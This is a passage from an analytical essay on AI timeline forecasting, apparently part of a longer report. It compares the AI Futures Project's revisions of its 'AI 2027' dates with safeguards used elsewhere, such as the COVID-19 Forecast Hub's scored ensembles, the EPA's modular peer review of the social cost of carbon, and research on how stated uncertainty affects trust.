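Nobody seems to have tested an AI timeline simulator on the public or officials in a controlled experiment. The closest evidence comes from research on jobs. For *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three survey experiments in which she told American workers how automation had affected jobs and how it probably would in the future. The workers became more convinced that machines threatened American jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade did not change. Similarly, the Hagen students' session with En-ROADS changed how they rated general approaches to climate policy but not how they judged real proposals.

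Those results may not carry over to AI timelines. Losing control of AI is a different kind of threat from losing a job, and a forecast about the next two years may affect people more than one about the next twenty. An early date can also persuade one person that the government should stop AI companies and another that it should help them beat China, which was less of a problem in the automation surveys. A survey that averaged the two responses could find no effect even if the date had strongly influenced both people. A useful experiment would randomly give people an early date, a late date or none, and ask separately about pausing AI and about racing China.

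### The cost of moving a date

In November 2025, after Kokotajlo said that his expectations had moved to around 2030, the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan argued on X that if a forecast called "AI 2027" becomes "AI 2030" within months, its authors should change the branding and not just a footnote. Other critics said that officials who hear an alarming date and then see it move will take the next warning less seriously.

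In January the group replied to its critics that it had never been confident in 2027 and had stressed its uncertainty several times in the scenario. Its medians at publication were later than 2027, which supports this. The reply doesn't fully answer Krishnan's complaint about the title, which gives a single year.

It is hard to tell how much credibility they lost by moving to a later date. Krishnan worked for an administration that had opposed strict AI rules before the scenario appeared, so the later date may only have given him another argument. Ten months afterwards, a Senate subcommittee still wanted to hear from Kokotajlo. The 2034 date in the newspapers did more obvious harm, because anyone who relaxed because of it would have been badly surprised by November 2026.

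Good forecasts should move in both directions without an obvious pattern, because a forecaster who can tell that the next revision will probably move a date later should already have moved it. Never moving a date does not make a forecaster more reliable. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later three times in 2025, a mild sign that he was adjusting too slowly. In 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, and it subtitled its April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

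The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained directly about this slowness in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thought the November changes were in the right direction, but that people should have made many of them months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast they were moving. He also thought some people were now overreacting, and put the chance of an AI that can replace human researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warned that a plan that works only if everything happens in 2027 is as bad as one that assumes there is more time. That is a fair objection to Jurkovic's advice, although a California law that slows AI companies would still be useful if takeoff came in 2030.

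The group will find it harder to explain its forecast if 2027 passes without such an AI. In 2025 it could say that 2027 was only the most likely year, but now all of its forecasters say that the AI will probably arrive then, provided nobody substantially slows AI down. Anthropic's six-week delay would not be much of an excuse, since the group has already estimated that it would postpone such an AI by two or three days.

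## Safeguards tried in other fields, and their use in AI forecasting

In early April 2020, while IHME's dashboard was showing Americans a single scenario from one team, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst opened the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Any team could submit weekly forecasts, using any method, if it answered the same questions as everyone else, such as how many deaths a state would report in each of the next four weeks. Teams had to give ranges as well as a middle estimate. The Hub asked for forecasts rather than conditional projections, though most teams still built in assumptions about policy. It combined the submissions into one forecast, called an ensemble, which the CDC published. By May 2022 the Hub had collected forecasts from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

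Because the teams answered the same questions, researchers could score them. The Hub's score penalises a range for being wide and for missing the outcome. For a single 95% range, it works like this:

score = width of the range + 40 × distance by which the outcome missed it

Lower scores are better. If a team forecasts 80 to 120 deaths and 130 people die, it scores 40 for the width of its range plus 40 for each of the 10 deaths above it, or 440. A team that forecast 50 to 150 scores 100. If 100 people die, the first team scores 40 and the second still scores 100. Very wide ranges, like those IHME adopted in April 2020, therefore worsen a team's score. The full score is a weighted average over several ranges, plus the error of the middle estimate.

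Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 28 models' forecasts over 79 weeks of deaths with a naive forecast that the coming weeks would look like the last one. The ensemble had 39% less error than the naive forecast, and 90% of outcomes fell inside its 95% ranges. Nine other models did no better than the naive forecast. IHME, which had rebuilt its model by then, had 21% less error, but its 95% ranges contained only 59% of outcomes.

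The two best individual models were almost as accurate as the ensemble, with 37% and 36% less error, but nobody could have known in April 2020 which two they would be. The ensemble made the best forecast less often than any other model, yet it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time.

Averaging helps because different teams make different mistakes. If *n* forecasts are equally good and the correlation between their errors is ρ (rho), then

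typical error of the average = typical error of one forecast × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging four forecasts halves the typical error if their errors are uncorrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging four forecasts reduces the typical error by only 8%, and averaging a thousand reduces it by 11%. The AI Futures Project's three methods for estimating when an Automated Coder will arrive are probably closer to the correlated case, since all three rely on one person's settings.

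The Hub's forecasts were least reliable when officials most needed them. The ensemble forecast too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. Compared with one-week forecasts, four-week forecasts had about 76% more error, and the 20-week forecasts made by two teams had three to four times as much.

Case forecasts did worse than death forecasts, because cases rise before deaths do and give less warning. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) found that the 95% ranges contained fewer than half of the outcomes when the big waves were growing. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021 for this reason. That is good evidence for scoring, since the agency withdrew forecasts that its own records showed were unreliable. The episode is less encouraging for AI forecasters, who are trying to predict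 a turning point years ahead.

### Shared questions about AI

AI forecasting has nothing like the Hub. The closest thing is a yearly survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports how accurate 421 people's forecasts were in the first survey.

| Measure | Starting point | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
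| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

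The forecasts for benchmarks were good, but those for effects on the wider world were poor. Anchoring may explain a little of the error on revenue, because the survey's starting figure was based partly on data from August 2024, and the true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the true figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

Forecasters who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, so a year of scoring did little to show whose long-range date was better. Some forecasters with late dates expect benchmark scores to rise just as fast, but think those scores are weaker evidence of how well machines do real work.

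The survey collected judgments, mostly from junior AI professionals who follow the same newsletter and posts, rather than results from rival models. Those models predict different things. Kwa's gives a date for 99% automation of AI research, Epoch AI's GATE gives one for automating all work, and the AI Futures Model gives one for an Automated Coder, so nobody can average them or tell which is doing best. The teams could instead forecast the same few things every quarter, such as the longest time horizon METR will have measured, the coding uplift in its next study, and the revenue of the leading company. This would make it possible to test new methods quickly. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reports that a model written by an AI system beat the Hub's ensemble on hospital admissions by about a tenth in the 2024–25 season. The AI Futures Project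 invited forecasts of benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion for 2026, and independent modelers could use the same questions.

### Splitting a model into parts

Economists who revised the social cost of carbon stopped averaging whole models. In the National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), a committee advised the government to replace the average of DICE, FUND and PAGE with one calculation in four modules. One module projects population, output and emissions, and the others cover climate, damage and discounting. Specialists could then build and check the module they understood.

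The committee objected to averaging because the three models projected different warming even when the government set the same long-term sensitivity to carbon dioxide in all of them. The differences came from the builders' separate choices, not from real disagreement among climate scientists. Averaging worked for the Hub partly because bad models could be identified from each week's outcomes. No one will ever be able to observe what a tonne of carbon dioxide really cost, so reviewers have to check the parts of each model.

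Modules also let researchers see which changes affect the result. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, started from DICE's estimate of $44 a tonne. New projections and a new climate model, with a discount rate of 3%, raised the estimate to $59. New damage estimates raised it to $80, and a discount rate of 2% raised it to $185. They attributed 74% of the increase to the lower discount rate, but that share depends on the order of the steps. The lower rate multiplied the estimate by about 2.3. If it had come first and multiplied $44 by the same factor, it would have added $58, or 41% of the increase.

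In 2023 seven outside experts reviewed the Environmental Protection Agency's version, and their comments are in the EPA's *External Letter Peer Review of Technical Support Document* (2023). Most praised the modules. Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton, said that they exposed expert judgments that the old approach had obscured, but complained that the report still left out the risk of extreme outcomes, much as Pindyck had ten years earlier. Karen Fisher-Vanden, an economist at Pennsylvania State University, found by reading a separate manual that the builders of one damage model had approximated the report's economic projections with a weighted mix of other scenarios instead of using them directly.

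Fisher-Vanden also warned that separate modules miss how one part affects another, such as when farms and power stations compete for the same scarce water. The problem would be worse for AI takeoff models, which consist mostly of feedback between their parts. The builders would have to run the parts together, but specialists could still review them separately. An economist who studies how well workers can replace equipment could judge the same estimate for coding labour and computing power without having a view on superintelligence.

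AI forecasters have adopted some of these safeguards. The AI Futures Project says which of its numbers are guesses, and P-Zero Research has begun to test one of them, research taste. Two outsiders used the published code of the 2025 models to find errors that moved the forecast by more than two years. But the AI Futures Project has no equivalent of the EPA's reviewers, whom a contractor chose from 60 candidates after checking for conflicts of interest. The National Academies recommended a fixed cycle of peer review, public comment and independent assessment about every five years. AI forecasters would need a much faster cycle because they revise their models every few months.

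### Changing every assumption at once

Many modelers test a result by changing one input at a time and leaving the rest at their defaults, which can badly understate the uncertainty. In the time-horizon example, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, so eleven doublings take 27 months. If the target is 20 doublings away instead of eleven, the date is about eight months later. If every doubling takes four months, it is about 17 months later. These delays sum to about two years, but making both changes together delays the date by more than four, because the distance to the target matters much more when the doublings don't speed up.

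In a global sensitivity analysis, the modeler varies everything uncertain at once and measures how much of the spread in the results comes from each input, alone and in combination with others. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020), a manifesto by 22 researchers in *Nature*, recommended doing this for a model's equations as well as its parameters. It also warned modelers against overconfidence and against hiding what they don't know. One of the 22, Daniel Sarewitz, told Medical Xpress (*Role models*, 2020) that they wanted "full and frank disclosure", not an end to quantification.

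The following year Wouter Edeling and colleagues tried the method on CovidSim, the program behind Imperial's Report 9. They found that 19 of its 940 parameters affected the results most, and that uncertainty in the inputs could be up to three times as large in the outputs. Even with the parameters varied, the simulated epidemics did not match the real one well, and the researchers concluded that the model's structure needed to be varied too.

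The AI Futures Project varies its parameters together in its Monte Carlo runs. Since August 2026 it has also varied one structural choice, how to decide what an Automated Coder requires, by mixing three methods. The rest of the structure, including the equation linking research effort to software efficiency, is the same in every run. Visitors to the website can enter their own parameters, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead each publish separate settings. Readers can see how much of the three forecasters' disagreement comes from their inputs, but not how much the dates would change with different equations. Economists could make the same comparison of inputs when Nordhaus ran Stern's numbers through DICE.

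### What ranges do to trust

Forecasters sometimes leave out ranges because they fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether this happens in 2020, in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. They gave some readers a figure, such as the number of unemployed people, and others the same figure with a range or a verbal warning that it was uncertain. A numerical range reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly, while a verbal warning reduced it more.

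Ranges can also help people make decisions. In a 2012 study by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, participants used overnight temperature forecasts to decide whether to pay for salting roads. Those who also saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more.

But a full admission of uncertainty may be less welcome. In 2019 Lauren Howe and colleagues showed Americans predictions of sea-level rise. Adding a best and a worst case increased trust in the scientists, but the gain disappeared when the text also said that nobody could quantify the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable. Forecasters may therefore gain no trust by adding such a warning, although it is often the most important thing to know about a range.

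In survey experiments on COVID-19 models in 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner found that playing down uncertainty could win support in the short term, but that later reversals in the projections could weaken this support or even reduce trust in science. Krishnan's complaint about the title *AI 2027* suggests that AI forecasters face the same risk.

The AI Futures Project publishes the dates by which it gives each milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, but its website still leads with a single date. Van der Bles's results suggest that showing a range beside that date would reduce trust only slightly, and it might have made the mistaken headlines of January 2026 less likely.

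### Grading AI 2027

Authors can check a detailed scenario against later events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast AI was progressing compared with the scenario. If AI takes ten months to reach a score that it reached in six and a half months in the scenario, progress is running at 65% of the scenario's pace.

In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but the figure depended on how they averaged. Grouping the 15 numerical predictions by category gave 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction once gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered a less direct sign of progress. That choice is reasonable, but it affects the projected date of the takeoff, which the scenario places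 in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace the takeoff would begin around December 2027, and at 84% around May 2027.

They also judged most of the verbal predictions to be on pace. One exception was the race between companies, where the scenario put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. They estimated the real lead among American companies at no more than two months. Verbal predictions are easier to grade generously, especially for the people who wrote them. A commenter also pointed out that nobody can yet grade the scenario's claims about whether AI systems are aligned.

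In August the group put the pace at 70% to 90%. The rise may be partly due to the group dropping some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power. The group also reported that China had not merged its AI projects, which the scenario said would happen by mid-2026, and that the survey measure of public concern about AI had hardly changed. It had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping programmers when the scenario began, so part of the shortfall came from a wrong starting estimate.

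The grading is useful and unusually open, but it does not test the group's probabilities. A scenario describes one future, so even a perfect match would not show whether events that the forecasters call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Testing that requires scoring many forecasts with stated ranges, as the Hub did. One such result is bad for the group, because its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's report implied in November. Quarterly forecasts of uplift and time horizons would provide dozens more results to score before anyone builds an Automated Coder.

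### Whether to publish a weak model

In June 2025, titotal criticised the curve and the code of the AI 2027 models and objected to people making life decisions based on "shoddy toy models". Lifland answered that the timelines model was imperfect but the "least bad" one available, and asked which better model titotal would use instead.

People who reject the model still have to choose careers and vote on laws based on some idea of when powerful AI will arrive, and without a model that idea is usually a hunch. One commenter in the discussion of the critique argued that a hunch deserves no special status and that people should compare it with models like this one. Outsiders could correct the 2025 model because the group had published its assumptions and code, but they can't check a hunch in the same way.

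Another blogger, who agreed with most of the technical criticism, argued that the consequences of being wrong also favour acting on the model. In the blogger's view, far more people do nothing about AI than overreact to it, and the reactions the blogger found, such as saving less for retirement or putting off having children, seemed reasonable hedges. Putting off children is harder to undo than the blogger allowed. In government there may be no safe middle course. Someone who expects AGI in three years might lobby a state legislature now, while someone who expects it in thirty might spend a decade building expertise, and a person who tries to do both will probably do neither well. If so, even rough evidence about when AGI will arrive is valuable.

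Critics reply that a formal model can be worse than none, because people may take a chart for research when they would have recognized the same guess as a hunch. titotal thought that *AI 2027* owed much of its success to combining a gripping story with what looked like rigorous modelling. Gregory Lewis argued in the comments that the critique, if right, did more than make 2027 a little less likely, because it meant the modelling should not have persuaded anyone who didn't already believe the scenario.

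Another commenter gave two examples from economics. Paul Samuelson's best-selling textbook projected in 1961 that the Soviet economy might overtake the American one between 1984 and 1997. The 1980 edition moved the dates to 2002–2012, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies shrank by an average of 0.1% a year when government debt exceeded 90% of GDP. Politicians cited the result to defend spending cuts. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, and two colleagues found that a spreadsheet formula had left out five countries. After correcting this error, along with choices about data and weighting that affected the result more, they got average growth of 2.2%.

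Sharing a model's workings helps others find errors, but corrections reach specialists much faster than they reach everyone else. Herndon found the error in the debt study because Reinhart and Rogoff had shared their spreadsheet, but by then governments had been citing the result for three years. Similarly, titotal published the critique of the AI 2027 models within three months, but the mistaken 2034 date was still in the news nine months after the AI Futures Project had corrected it.

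This makes the case for publishing strong when readers can examine the model in detail. The case is much weaker when the model is used to support a popular story, especially one whose date did not come from the model. The group could have had both benefits by giving critics the code a few months before it released the scenario. The EPA took 13 months to go from a draft of its carbon price to the final version, which would be too slow for AI, but titotal's review took less than three months.

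Later events do not settle the dispute, because the 2025 code will still have contained the errors even if AI can replace a company's researchers in 2027 and the early dates turn out closer than many critics expected. Lifland accepted part of titotal's advice, which was to make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and avoid actions that would backfire badly if the forecast were wrong. But Lifland still objected that nobody can choose such a plan without some idea of how likely different futures are, and that titotal had not given a probability for AGI by 2030.
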